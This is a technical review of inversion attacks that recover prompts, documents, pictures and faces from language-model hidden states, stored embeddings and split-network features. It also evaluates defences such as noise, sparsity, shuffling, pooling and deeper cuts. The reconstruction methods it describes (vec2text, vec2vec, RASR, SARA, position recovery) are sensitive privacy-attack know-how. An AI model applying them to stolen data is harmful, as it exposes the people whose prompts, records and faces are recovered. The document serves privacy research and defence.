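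In this system, each extra layer run locally adds only about 3 milliseconds per token, while a round trip to the cloud takes about 80. But the server also returns hidden states that are only two layers away from the model's answer, so to protect the reply, the user would also need to run more of the last layers locally.

An attacker with access to the client software can produce any number of training pairs by submitting text. If each organisation has its own secret layers, the server's operator would need hidden states for text it already knows, such as a public document it knows an employee submitted. A few pages of such text might be enough for a basic attack.

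Dong and colleagues tested what happens when the secret model is a modified version of a public one. They trained a detector to identify the public model from the hidden states, and it picked the right one of three model families almost every time. They then adjusted a copy of Llama 3 to imitate a version that a developer had retrained on medical text. With this copy, Token Basis Selection reached an F1 score of 43 per cent on mental-health prompts, compared with 98 per cent on similar prompts with the true weights. Changing the weights therefore gave substantial protection against attacks that depend on them.

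It gave much less protection against a trained decoder. Dong and colleagues treated recovery as translation and trained T5, a small text-to-text model, to turn hidden states into prompts. With query access to Llama 3.1 and training prompts from the same collection as the test prompts, the decoder recovered 61 per cent of short prompts exactly and reached an F1 score of 97 per cent. A decoder trained on about 9,500 general prompts also worked well on long mental-health prompts, but it failed on programming prompts, which differed too much from its training data. Its errors were harder to notice than those of a search, because it wrote fluent text and sometimes left out whole sentences.

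Such a decoder can work on a model that the attacker never queried. Dong and colleagues trained one on Llama 3.1 and used it on the closely related Llama 3 without retraining, and it still reached an F1 score of 79 per cent on the mental-health prompts. An attacker might therefore train a decoder on a public model and use it against a private version of that model. Neither developer had changed the weights to prevent inversion, so retraining for that purpose might work better, but Cunningham leaves that for future work. Other designs also scramble the hidden states with a secret permutation, as discussed in a later section.

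### Prompts that include a picture

Many newer models accept a picture along with the text. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, and the language model processes these as if they were tokens. The text usually follows the picture, so the text's hidden states depend on both.

*Inverting the Hidden* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) attacks two such models, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA, using hidden states intercepted about two thirds of the way through their layers. The attacker knows the weights of the part of the model that runs on the device and has a collection of similar images and texts. The attack, called RASR, uses one trained decoder to reconstruct the image and another to reconstruct the text. It then runs both reconstructions through the model and adjusts them so that their hidden states more closely match the intercepted ones. For the text, it rechecks only the tokens that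 the decoder predicted with low confidence.

RASR exactly recovered 99 per cent of 120 questions about pictures from each model. SipIt recovered 93 per cent from LLaVA but only 38 per cent from Qwen3-VL. SipIt's guarantee holds only if the attacker knows everything before the current token, which here includes a picture the attacker can only approximate. This probably explains at least some of its failures.

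The pictures were much less exact. On celebrity faces, RASR's PSNR was 19.2 decibels for both models, or a typical error of about 11 per cent of the brightness range. The best earlier attack reached 15.6 decibels on Qwen3-VL and 15.2 on LLaVA. The reconstructions keep the layout and colours of the originals, but Jin and colleagues did not test whether anyone could identify the people.

### Reading personal traits directly

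An attacker may not need a reconstruction. Jin and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all positions in a face photograph, which discards most of the information about where things are. They then trained a linear classifier for each of ten traits, including sex, youth, hair colour and glasses, on 5,000 labelled photographs and tested the classifiers on 2,000 others.

Averaged over the ten traits, balanced accuracy was 82 per cent at the first layer of Qwen3-VL and 77 per cent at the last, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The results for LLaVA were similar. The lowest result for any trait at any tested layer was 59 per cent. Running more layers on the device therefore did little to hide these traits, even though nothing required the language model to report them.

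Unlike RASR, this attack doesn't need the encoder's weights or an image decoder. It needs only labelled examples and their hidden states. However, it was tested on visible traits in celebrity portraits, so the test doesn't show how well a classifier could infer less obvious traits, such as an illness, from a written prompt. A defence that passes only reconstruction tests could still leave such information exposed, just as the office sensor's features still identified the speakers even though the words were lost.

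## Recovering documents and faces from stored embeddings

The attacks on prompts used a separate hidden state for every token. A search database usually keeps one vector for a whole passage, so an attacker can't recover the text one token at a time. However, an attacker who steals a copy of the database can work on it for as long as they like.

### Why companies guard embeddings less than documents

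Vector databases, which store embeddings for search, often measure how near two of them are by cosine similarity. This compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Many company chatbots use a database of stored embeddings to find passages related to a user's question, and a language model then answers from those passages.

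Companies often rent the database from another firm. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes an arrangement in which the owner uploads only embeddings and keeps the documents. The host answers each search with the number of the matching document, which the owner then looks up. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) point out in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* that nobody can read a page by looking at its vectors, so it is easy to treat the vectors as less sensitive than the page. Some organisations may even store embeddings instead of text to comply with rules that limit the data they keep, but Elaasar and Lopes (2026) warn in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* that the text may still be recoverable.

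Thieves can sometimes reach these databases easily. In April 2025 the security company UpGuard found 1,170 databases running Chroma, a popular vector database program, that were accessible from the internet. According to Legit Security's *The risks lurking in publicly exposed GenAI development services*, vector databases often store readable text beside the embeddings, so a thief may not need inversion. Inversion matters when a company stores the text separately, as with a rented database or a backup that contains only vectors.

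### How vec2text guesses and corrects

Morris and colleagues' attack, vec2text, needs a stolen embedding z and the ability to query the encoder f that produced it. It works as follows:

1. A first network reads z and writes a guess at the text.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the encoder to get its embedding.
3. A second network, the corrector, reads z, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two, and the guess itself. It then writes a better guess.
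4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the two embeddings match or stop getting closer.

The table follows one of their examples, a Wikipedia sentence about the German glass artist Nabo Gass.

| Guess | Date of birth | Place of birth | Described as | Similarity to z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| Second | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
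| Third | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| Fourth | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The third guess lacks only a comma, and the fourth is exact. As with hidden states, the attacker can tell from an exact match that the text is right.

Vec2text exactly recovered 92 per cent of 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with the open encoder GTR-base. This took 50 rounds of correction, with several candidate texts kept at each round. With a single candidate it recovered 40.6 per cent, and the first guess was never exactly right. Most of the success comes from embedding each guess and comparing the result with the target embedding. In a separate test, a corrector with this feedback recovered 52.0 per cent, while one without it recovered 4.2 per cent. Starting from random tokens instead of a sensible first guess made almost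 no difference.

Longer texts were much harder to recover. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, a leading commercial encoder at the time, vec2text exactly recovered 60.9 per cent of 32-token passages but only 8.0 per cent of passages averaging 81 tokens. An inexact reconstruction can still do harm. From embeddings of hospital notes cut to 32 tokens, Morris and colleagues recovered 26 per cent of the notes exactly but 89 per cent of the patients' and staff members' full names, which were invented for the test. A later reproduction, *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), reached a token F1 (a measure of word overlap) of 79 per cent on the Wikipedia passages after one correction, compared with 80 per cent in the original.

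### The 2026 test on commercial encoders

Elaasar and Lopes tested vec2text on two newer commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, alongside GTR-base. For each encoder, they trained the attack on 8.8 million short web passages. Training took about two and a half days on five graphics cards for each commercial encoder. They then attacked 800 texts of each of five types, each text 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the share recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

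| Type of text | GTR-base | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrased general instructions | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

The "instructions" are requests that people might type to a chatbot. The health-related ones are not medical records, and many begin with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have made them easier to guess. Elaasar and Lopes did not test how often the attack would succeed without an embedding. But a language model would almost never produce a particular dozen-word sentence by chance, so the exact matches are good evidence that the embeddings leak text.

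A stronger attack would probably recover more. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five corrections and kept one candidate, whereas Morris and colleagues' best results used 50 corrections and several candidates. The 2023 attack recovered 92 per cent of its passages from the same encoder, GTR-base, although those passages came from the same collection as its training data. The lower figures in the table therefore don't show that embeddings have become safer. Elaasar and Lopes also trained each attack only once, so another run could change the ranking of the three encoders.

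The length limit matters more for real documents. A question such as "What are the early symptoms of type 2 diabetes in a middle-aged adult?" has 70 characters, so the results apply directly to search queries, chat messages and email subject lines. But companies usually cut reports and contracts into passages before embedding them, and a 300-word passage is more than 20 times as long as these test sentences. Vec2text is unlikely to reproduce 47 per cent of such passages word for word.

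In Morris and colleagues' tests on other collections, recovery declined with text length. Token F1 was 98.6 per cent for questions averaging 16 tokens, 72.7 per cent for passages averaging 95, and 51.5 per cent for news articles cut to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Some of that last score comes from common words, since the first guess alone scored 34.8 per cent. The researchers did not test texts longer than 128 tokens.

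### Adding noise or a secret scale

Morris and colleagues also tried adding random noise to every number in GTR-base's embeddings. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced search quality by only 2 per cent, but it cut the attack's BLEU score, which measures matching runs of words, to 13 per cent of its original value. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 made search useless.

The smaller amount of noise probably disrupts the corrector more than it hides the text. GTR-base's embeddings have length 1. Suppose a wrong guess has a similarity of 0.99 to the true embedding, so the right text leads by 0.01. The noise typically changes that lead by 0.01 × √0.02, or about 0.0014. The wrong guess would look better only if the change were about seven times larger. An attacker who finds the right text would therefore still recognise it. Morris and colleagues note that a corrector trained on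 noisy embeddings might do better.

Another proposed defence multiplies every embedding by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) explains that the attacker can undo this by rescaling each vector to length 1. For example, a secret number of 7 turns (3, 4) into (21, 28), but both vectors become (0.6, 0.8) when rescaled.

### Translating embeddings from an unknown encoder

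Vec2text fails if the attacker can't query the encoder. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares later reconstruction attacks and finds that each needs either access to the encoder or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Even Zero2Text, which needs no training, has to submit its guesses to the victim's encoder.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that removes both requirements. The thief has a large set of stolen embeddings and knows only that they come from, say, English text. Vec2vec translates them into the embedding space of a different encoder that the thief can use freely.

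An attacker can translate stolen embeddings into the space of a known encoder because different encoders tend to place the same texts close together, even when their numbers look unrelated. Applying the same rotation to every vector in a database changes the numbers but none of the cosine similarities. Two encoders can differ in much the same way, although the true relation is more complicated than a rotation. The attacker looks for a translation that makes the overall pattern of the stolen embeddings fit the pattern the known encoder produces on other texts.

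Jha and colleagues train one translator F from the unknown space to the known one and another, G, in the opposite direction. Other networks try to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translators learn to fool them. That alone isn't enough, because F could turn an embedding about tax into a perfectly realistic embedding about football. The training therefore also penalises the round-trip error

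‖G(F(u)) − u‖²

and changes in the similarities between pairs of embeddings. In one test, the correct embedding was the closest to its translation 91 per cent of the time, out of 8,192 candidates. Without the penalty on similarities, or without the one on round trips, the rate fell to zero.

Across 20 pairings of five text encoders, the rate was between 82 and 100 per cent on texts like those used for training. Hospital records were harder, and the rate for them ranged from 1 to 60 per cent when the two encoders had different base networks.

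The thief can then compare each translated embedding with the known encoder's embeddings of possible topics or diseases. Jha and colleagues did this for hospital records with a list of 2,673 disease descriptions. Across 14 pairings of encoders with different base networks, at least one of the ten closest descriptions was correct for 9 to 36 per cent of records. Using the right encoder, with no translation, would have given 76 to 100 per cent. In two of the pairings, translation worked no better than comparing the stolen embeddings untranslated.

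They also used an existing inversion method to write text from the translated embeddings of 50 emails from the defunct energy company Enron. With the best pairings of encoders, GPT-4o classified the output as revealing some information about up to 80 per cent of the emails. This is a much weaker standard than exact recovery. For example, an email to John about trades for a particular day became a vague sentence about future transactions and "John G". A thief could use such output to pick out emails worth investigating, but could not trust its details.

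vec2vec's success also depends on how many embeddings are stolen. In one test with a million embeddings from the known encoder, 81 per cent of matches were correct with 50,000 stolen embeddings, but only 1 per cent with 10,000. A small company's database may therefore be too small for vec2vec, though a thief who can identify and query the company's encoder doesn't need vec2vec.

### Redrawing a page from a thousand vectors

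Some newer search systems treat each page as a picture, divide it into small patches and store a vector for every patch, rather than one vector for the whole document. This lets them search tables, diagrams and scanned pages without first converting them to text. Liu and colleagues attacked an encoder of this kind, Tomoro-ColQwen3-8B, which stores an average of 1,241 vectors of 320 numbers per page. That is nearly 400,000 numbers, compared with 1,536 in an embedding from text-embedding-3-small.

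Liu and colleagues assumed a thief who has the stored vectors and public encoders but no information about the pages. The thief first has to identify which encoder produced the vectors. To do this, the researchers ran 2,000 public pages through each of 13 candidate encoders and chose the one whose vectors most resembled the stolen ones. This identified the right encoder in all 26,000 tests, each using the vectors of a single page. Keeping the name of a public encoder secret therefore offers little protection.

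The thief then works out the shape of the page. A page with 1,240 vectors might have 40 rows of 31 patches, or 62 rows of 20. The database stores the vectors row by row, so if each row has 31 patches, vectors 31 places apart come from patches one directly above the other and tend to be similar. The thief checks each possible row length for this similarity, a method that found the right shape for 99.2 per cent of pages.

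Finally, a generator draws the page. Liu and colleagues trained it on about 683,000 public pages using flow matching, the method behind FIA-Flow. It starts from random noise and takes 50 steps, whereas FIA-Flow corrects a blurred estimate in one. The researchers also left out the extra training objectives that sharpen FIA-Flow's pictures, because these might make the generator add text that the vectors don't contain.

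Text-recognition software read 47.4 per cent of the original words in the redrawn pages. As a baseline, Liu and colleagues returned the training page with the most similar vectors, which recovered 23.4 per cent because similar documents share many words. The generator without any vectors recovered 0.1 per cent. In one statistical table, chosen as an illustration, 59 of 60 numbers were correct and the other changed from 58 to 53, an error that looks as convincing as the correct numbers around it. A thief could redraw the page several times and trust only the text that stays the same, since two drawings from the same vectors agreed mainly on text that was in the original.

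Liu and colleagues also ran each redrawn page through the encoder and used the result to search all 19,252 stored pages. The original came first 98.4 per cent of the time, and 97.7 per cent when a different encoder did the comparison. This test measures how faithful the redrawn page is to the original, and it detects partly formed letters that the text-recognition software can't read. A thief who already has a document wouldn't need this search to check whether the database contains it, because encoding the document would reproduce its stored vectors.

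The attack was weaker against a second encoder, ColQwen3.5-4.5B. The original page ranked first 70.2 per cent of the time, but the attack recovered 7.9 per cent of the words, less than the 22.3 per cent recovered by returning a similar training page. An attack on the first encoder with similar training data recovered 55.5 per cent, so the smaller training set doesn't explain the gap.

### Pooling and shuffling the page's vectors

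Two cheap changes to the database seemed to stop the attack. Pooling merges similar vectors to save space. Shuffling stores all the vectors in a random order, different for each page. Shuffling has no effect on search, because the score of a page d for a query q is

S(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

Each query vector qᵢ counts only its best match among the page's vectors dⱼ, wherever that match is stored.

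| What the database stores | Vectors per page | Search quality kept | Words recovered | Numbers, acronyms and capitalised words recovered | Original page ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vectors in order | 1,241 | 100% | 47.4% | 45.0% | 98.4% |
| Pooled to a third | 413 | 99.2% | 7.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Pooled to a ninth | 137 | 97.8% | 8.1% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Shuffled | 1,241 | 100% | 8.4% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
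| Shuffled, after the attacker restores the order | 1,241 | 100% | 23.1% | 21.2% | 93.5% |

Shuffling the vectors fails because the encoder uses the whole page to compute each one, so each vector also contains some information about its patch's position. Liu and colleagues trained a network to predict each patch's row and column, and training took less than an hour on one graphics card. A matching algorithm then assigned each vector to a different position on the page. These positions were off by an average of 1.8 rows and 4.5 columns, compared with 12.6 and 11.3 for a random order.

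With the order roughly restored, the original page ranked first 93.5 per cent of the time, up from 3.8 per cent. The attack recovered fewer words, because readable text needs more precise positions, and whole lines sometimes appeared at the wrong height. Its word recall of 23.1 per cent is no better than that of returning a similar training page. But it recovers 21.2 per cent of the numbers, acronyms and capitalised words, compared with 14.6 per cent for the similar page, so it does recover some details specific to the original.

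Liu and colleagues could not invert the pooled vectors, and how well pooling protects a page remains an open question. The table gives a reason for caution. The first attack on shuffled vectors did about as badly as the attacks on pooled ones, even though shuffling had removed nothing but the order. The generator may simply be unable to use vectors without positions. Pooling does discard information, but Liu and colleagues did not try to recover positions for pooled vectors, so their results can't show how much of the page is left. (Shuffling the features of split image classifiers raises similar questions, which the next section takes up.)

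### Inverting face templates

Face-recognition engineers call each enrolled person's stored embedding a template. A thief who steals a template only needs to produce a picture that the system accepts as the same person, not recover the enrolment photograph itself.

*Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an attack for impersonating someone whose face template has been stolen. The attacker, who can also query the encoder, trains a decoder on public or synthetic faces and uses it to reconstruct the victim's face from the template. The attacker then submits the reconstructed face to the same recognition system, or to another one where the victim is enrolled.

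Researchers usually report how often a recognition system accepts the reconstructed face as a match, and this rate depends heavily on the similarity threshold. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) uses a recogniser not involved in the attack and accepts a match when the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the real face is at least about 0.11. At this threshold, the recogniser wrongly accepts strangers about as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. Banks and border agencies would need far fewer false acceptances, so they would set a higher threshold, and some of the reconstructions would fail to meet it.

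The international standard for protecting biometric information, ISO/IEC 24745, covers this threat. Its second edition (ISO, 2022) lists irreversibility and unlinkability among its privacy requirements. Irreversibility means that nobody can reconstruct the face from the template, and unlinkability means that nobody can tell whether templates in two databases belong to the same person. Ordinary embeddings have trouble meeting either requirement. An encoder has to give similar embeddings to different photographs of one person, so if two companies use the same encoder, a thief can match customers across their databases by comparing templates, without reconstructing any faces.

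The standard also covers renewability, the ability to replace a stolen template. A face embedding is harder to replace than a password because a new photograph of the same face will produce nearly the same embedding. A replaceable template must therefore also depend on something that can change, such as a secret key.

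## Sending fewer, shuffled or deeper features

A device can try to protect the features it uploads without any new training. It can upload only the largest features, shuffle the features, drop some of them, or run more layers before uploading. Each of these measures makes some known attacks fail, but an attacker who knows about the measure and adapts to it is harder to stop.

### Keeping only the largest features

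Uploading fewer features saves bandwidth and seems likely to reveal less. *Leveraging Sparsity for Privacy in Collaborative Inference* (Höfler, Müller and Samek, 2026) builds a defence on this idea, combined with added noise. A later study by the same team (Hoefler and colleagues) tested how much protection comes from dropping features alone.

They split an 18-layer ResNet after its second group of layers. The device computes 8,192 features for each 64-by-64-pixel photograph in TinyImageNet, a collection with 200 classes. It keeps the largest 5 per cent (409) and sets the rest to zero.

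The server then needs both the values of the kept features and their positions. For example, to send (0, 0, 7, 0, 2), the device sends the values 7 and 2 and the positions 3 and 5. If the device keeps a fraction ρ of the features, the positions cost at most about

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per feature. At ρ = 0.05, this is 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074, or 0.29 bits. The values take 16 bits each, but only one feature in 20 has one, so they add 0.8 bits. The total is 1.09 bits per feature, compared with 16 when the device sends everything. The positions for a whole photograph fit in about 290 bytes.

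Hoefler and colleagues tested the positions and the values separately to find out which one leaks. In one test, the attacker received only the positions, as a mask with a one for each kept feature and a zero for the rest. In the other, the attacker received the true values at positions drawn at random for each photograph. They trained a separate decoder for each test, using faces from the FaceScrub collection, and got these results.

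| What the attacker receives | Bits per feature | SSIM, photographs | SSIM, faces | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 16 | 0.559 | 0.840 | 38.4% |
| Largest 5%, values and positions | 1.09 | 0.435 | 0.754 | 24.9% |
| Positions only | 0.29 | 0.428 | 0.751 | 24.5% |
| Values at random positions | 1.09 | 0.145 | 0.290 | 1.1% |
| Random positions, no values | 0.29 | 0.142 | 0.276 | 0.6% |

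Nearly all the leakage came from the positions. Adding the values raised the SSIM for photographs by only 0.007. Without the right positions, the values produced reconstructions no better than an average of all the photographs, which scores 0.145. Two much larger decoders designed for unordered lists of values did no better.

Positions are informative because each one stands for a particular pattern at a particular place, such as a dark-to-light edge near the top left. If a feature is among the 409 largest, that pattern was strong there, and the value adds only how strong. The attacker needs both the pattern and the place, since the SSIM fell to about 0.13 when Hoefler and colleagues scrambled either one alone. Dosovitskiy and Brox had similarly found that almost all the information in one layer of AlexNet was in which features were zero.

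Sparsity therefore cut the upload to a fifteenth of its size but lowered the SSIM for photographs by only about a fifth. Keeping 2 per cent of the features again halved the data needed to send the positions, to 0.14 bits, and an attacker with only the positions still reached an SSIM of 0.349.

For faces, the decoder might have memorised people in its training data instead of reconstructing the person in front of the camera. Hoefler and colleagues checked this by training it on one set of people and testing it on 211 others. From the positions alone, the right person was the top match 20.8 per cent of the time, about 44 times the chance rate of 0.47 per cent, and among the top five 45.3 per cent of the time. The rate would be lower in a gallery of thousands, but a gallery of 211 is realistic for an office or a school.

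The positions are also hard to hide, because the server relies on them too. An unmodified server classified 49.8 per cent of TinyImageNet photographs correctly from the positions alone, compared with 53.1 per cent from all the features. If the device randomises the positions, the server can't use them. If it keeps the same positions for every photograph, they reveal nothing, but the values at those positions start to leak information about the photograph. With fixed positions, the server was also only 11 per cent accurate at 3.2 bits per feature.

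Hoefler and colleagues report 15.5 per cent accuracy for random positions without values, which looks wrong. A mask unrelated to the photograph can't beat a blind guess among 200 classes, which is right 0.5 per cent of the time. The reconstruction scores don't depend on this figure because they don't involve the server.

### Why an audit needs more than one attack

Hoefler and colleagues also attacked the same features with a search that uses the encoder's weights. On the full sparse features of faces, the search reached an SSIM of 0.436. On the positions alone, it reached 0.076, while the trained decoder reached 0.751.

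With a mask, a tiny change to the pixels usually changes none of the positions, so the search has no direction to follow. Hoefler and colleagues therefore used a substitute that does change smoothly:

mismatch = −(average feature at the kept positions) + (average of the largest features elsewhere)

The second average covers as many features as the mask keeps. Suppose an encoder produces two features from the user's photograph, 0.8 and 0.7, and the mask keeps only the first. The true photograph scores −0.8 + 0.7 = −0.1, but a false image that produces 5 and 0 scores −5. The search picks the false image because exaggerating the kept features lowers the score. A decoder avoids this by learning from examples which photographs usually go with which masks.

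In a control using random positions, which contain no information about the face, the search scored 0.143. It did worse with the true positions, which confirms that the attack was at fault. An auditor who ran only this search would have approved an upload from which one stranger in five can be identified.

An audit should therefore include a decoder trained on enough data. With 100 auxiliary photographs, the decoder reached an SSIM of only 0.173 on TinyImageNet positions, barely above the 0.145 for an average image. With 100,000, it reached 0.414. The photographs didn't have to show the same kinds of object, since a decoder trained on some classes worked equally well on others. The choice of decoder matters too. Perera and colleagues report that their generator-based attack still outperforms older attacks on compressed and defended features, in most cases by a wider margin.

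### Shuffling image patches

A device running a vision transformer can also shuffle the features before uploading them, which takes little computation. The standard ViT-B/16 cuts a photograph into a 14-by-14 grid of patches and represents each of the 196 patches by a vector of 768 numbers, called a token. The device can upload the tokens in a random order without changing the server's answer.

Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications*, proved why this works and proposed it as a privacy measure. If the rows of Z are the tokens, P is any reordering of the rows, and Enc is a stack of transformer layers, then

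Enc(PZ) = P Enc(Z)

Shuffling the layers' input shuffles their output in the same way, because the layers ignore token order. A transformer encodes each patch's position by adding a position embedding, a different vector for each place in the grid, to the patch's token before the first layer. The device shuffles the tokens after this step, so each token keeps its position embedding.

Suppose three patches have contents 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2, and their position embeddings are 1, 2 and 3. Adding them gives the tokens 1.3, 2.7 and 3.2. The whole-number part of each token gives the patch's original position, even after the tokens are shuffled. Real layers mix position and content in more complicated ways, but an attacker can train a network to separate them.

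Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026), in *Position Matters*, did this for a ViT-B/16 that classifies ImageNet photographs. They first tried an ordinary decoder, which expects the tokens in grid order. Shuffling the tokens reduced the SSIM of its reconstructions from 0.700 to 0.246 on average across all the cuts they tested, a drop that could easily be mistaken for protection.

Leggio and colleagues' own attack, SARA, first restores the order of the tokens. A small transformer reads the shuffled tokens and estimates the probability that each token came from each of the 196 places in the grid. SARA puts each token in its most likely place, and if two tokens have the same most likely place, it keeps the one with the higher probability. A second network fills any empty places by predicting the missing tokens from the others. An ordinary decoder then turns the completed grid into a picture. The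 attacker can create the training data by running public photographs through the encoder and shuffling the results. Leggio and colleagues used a quarter of ImageNet's training set.

At many of the cuts, SARA reconstructed shuffled photographs about as well as the ordinary decoder reconstructed unshuffled ones. Even a simple linear predictor placed tokens from early layers almost perfectly, but it did much worse on deeper layers, where the small transformer remained accurate. Positions could be inferred in a similar way from the page vectors in the previous section.

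Leggio and colleagues then removed the position embeddings and retrained the device's layers to work without them. With the cut after the fourth layer, SARA's SSIM on shuffled tokens was 0.385, and the classifier was still 80.9 per cent accurate. This supports the view that position embeddings cause much of the leak. They also trained the device's layers against a position predictor, which lowered the SSIM to 0.280 but also lowered the accuracy to 72.2 per cent.

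The defence worked less well on MAE-B/16, a transformer first trained to fill in missing patches. The SSIM of SARA's reconstructions from its shuffled tokens rose from 0.384 after the second layer to 0.501 after the eighth. Filling in missing patches requires learning how patches fit together, so the network probably recovers their arrangement from their contents.

Shuffling has also been used to defend against a different attacker, a user trying to steal the server's weights. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* that it gives weaker protection in this setting than earlier work had claimed.

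### Dropping or merging patches

Unlike shuffling, dropping tokens removes information. Leggio and colleagues tested random dropping and ToMe, which merges similar tokens. Both cut the number of tokens by a fixed r after every layer, so after k layers the device has 196 − kr tokens left. With r = 40 and a cut after the fourth layer, it uploads 36.

They chose r at each cut with a score that weighted accuracy more heavily than resistance to SARA. With these settings, dropping and merging substantially degraded reconstructions from ViT-B/16 only at the later cuts. For MAE-B/16, the SSIM of SARA's reconstructions stayed above 0.5 at every cut, including the one with 36 randomly chosen patches out of 196.

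The surviving tokens can carry information about the missing ones because transformer layers mix information between patches before the device drops any tokens. SARA also fills the gaps with plausible content, which can raise the SSIM without recovering what was there. Leggio and colleagues note that their measures don't account for which parts of a picture matter most. If the device drops the patches that show a small face in a crowd, the face may be missing from the reconstruction even though the SSIM for the whole scene is high. The researchers did not test whether anyone could identify people in the reconstructions.

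### Cutting the network later

The earliest advice to designers was to run more layers on the device, because reconstructions usually get worse with depth. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference*, argue that depth helps only if the features lose mutual information with the input. With H(X) for the uncertainty about the input and H(X | Z) for what remains once the attacker has the features, this is

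I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

Suppose a user sends one of eight equally likely photographs, four of cats and four of dogs. Before seeing any features, the attacker has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. If the encoder gives each photograph different features, the features identify the photograph, so the mutual information between photograph and features is 3 bits. If it gives all the cats one set of features and all the dogs another, four photographs remain possible. That leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Further layers can move an encoder from the first case towards the second, but this is not guaranteed.

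Liu and colleagues expect the change to happen where features of the same class draw together. They measure this by the average squared distance of the features zᵢ in a class from their centre μ:

R² = (1/N) Σ ‖zᵢ − μ‖²

Here N is the number of photographs in the class. A smaller R² leaves less room for differences between two cats, so it raises their lower bound on the attacker's remaining uncertainty:

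H(X | Z) ≥ H(X) − H(Y) − (D/2) ln(2πe R²/D) − κ

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the class, D is the number of features, and κ corrects for the limited precision of stored numbers.

For evidence, they trained decoders to reconstruct small photographs from the features of IR-152, a 152-layer residual network, and VGG19, an older design. The cuts in VGG19 are numbered by counting every operation, not only the convolutions.

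| Network and cut | Number of features | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-152, block 25 | 16,384 | 22.2 | 0.78 |
| IR-152, block 48 | 16,384 | 22.2 | 0.78 |
| IR-152, block 49 | 8,192 | 17.4 | 0.53 |
| IR-152, block 51 | 8,192 | 17.3 | 0.52 |
| VGG19, operation 17 | 65,536 | 23.4 | 0.81 |
| VGG19, operation 26 | 65,536 | 17.9 | 0.56 |
| VGG19, operation 30 | 32,768 | 16.6 | 0.45 |
| VGG19, operation 39 | 32,768 | 13.4 | 0.25 |

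Twenty-three extra blocks in IR-152 gave no protection, and then a single block tripled the mean squared error. That block also halved the number of features, which could explain the increase by itself. VGG19 is better evidence for the theory, because its reconstructions got much worse between operations 17 and 26, and again between 30 and 39, while the number of features stayed the same.

The difference between the networks probably comes from skip connections, which residual networks have and VGG19 lacks. These connections add a block's input to its output and so carry detail forward. Liu and colleagues found no safe cut in a small vision transformer, where even the last of the six layers gave accurate reconstructions. Every layer of that network keeps 128 numbers for each patch of 48 colour values, so it has plenty of room for the original detail.

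These results show that depth alone is a poor guide to safety. The link to mutual information is less certain because Liu and colleagues did not measure mutual information directly, and R² is an imperfect substitute. Dividing every feature by ten would reduce R² by 99 per cent but hide essentially nothing, since the attacker could multiply by ten. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the lower bound may be too loose to guarantee any uncertainty.

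Stronger attacks could also recover more after the jump. Liu and colleagues improved their decoder but gained only 0.6 decibels at block 50, compared with 1.9 at block 40. However, they did not try a pretrained image generator, which helped Ren and colleagues recover more detail than earlier attacks across a range of networks and layers.

Relying on one attacker is dangerous for language models too. *Unveiling the Depth-Performance Dilemma in Split-Federated Fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) tested a small decoder on GPT-2 and Llama 3. The decoder recovered fewer tokens from deeper cuts, and none from the deepest cut in Llama 3. The injectivity theorem and the attacks on deep hidden states described earlier suggest that much of the information is still there and the small decoder can't extract it, although the paper treats the result as a loss of information with depth.

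A later cut also means more computation on the device. Liu and colleagues measured this computation on a desktop processor, which is faster than the processors in most phones and sensors.

| Cost on the device | VGG19, operation 30 | IR-152, block 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the network's weights | 2.5% | 77.9% |
| Memory for the weights | 13 MB | 185 MB |
| Time per photograph | 2.65 ms | 16.1 ms |
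| Energy per photograph | 1.2 J | 6.3 J |
| Size of the upload | 128 KB | 32 KB |

VGG19's much lower reported load on the device is for a cut at operation 30, before the network's second large drop in reconstruction quality. Liu and colleagues don't report the load for operation 39. The 2.5 per cent figure is also misleadingly low, because most of VGG19's weights are in the fully connected layers at the end. An uncompressed 64-by-64-pixel photograph takes only 12 kilobytes, so at this size the device uploads more data at either cut than if it sent the picture, unless it compresses the features.

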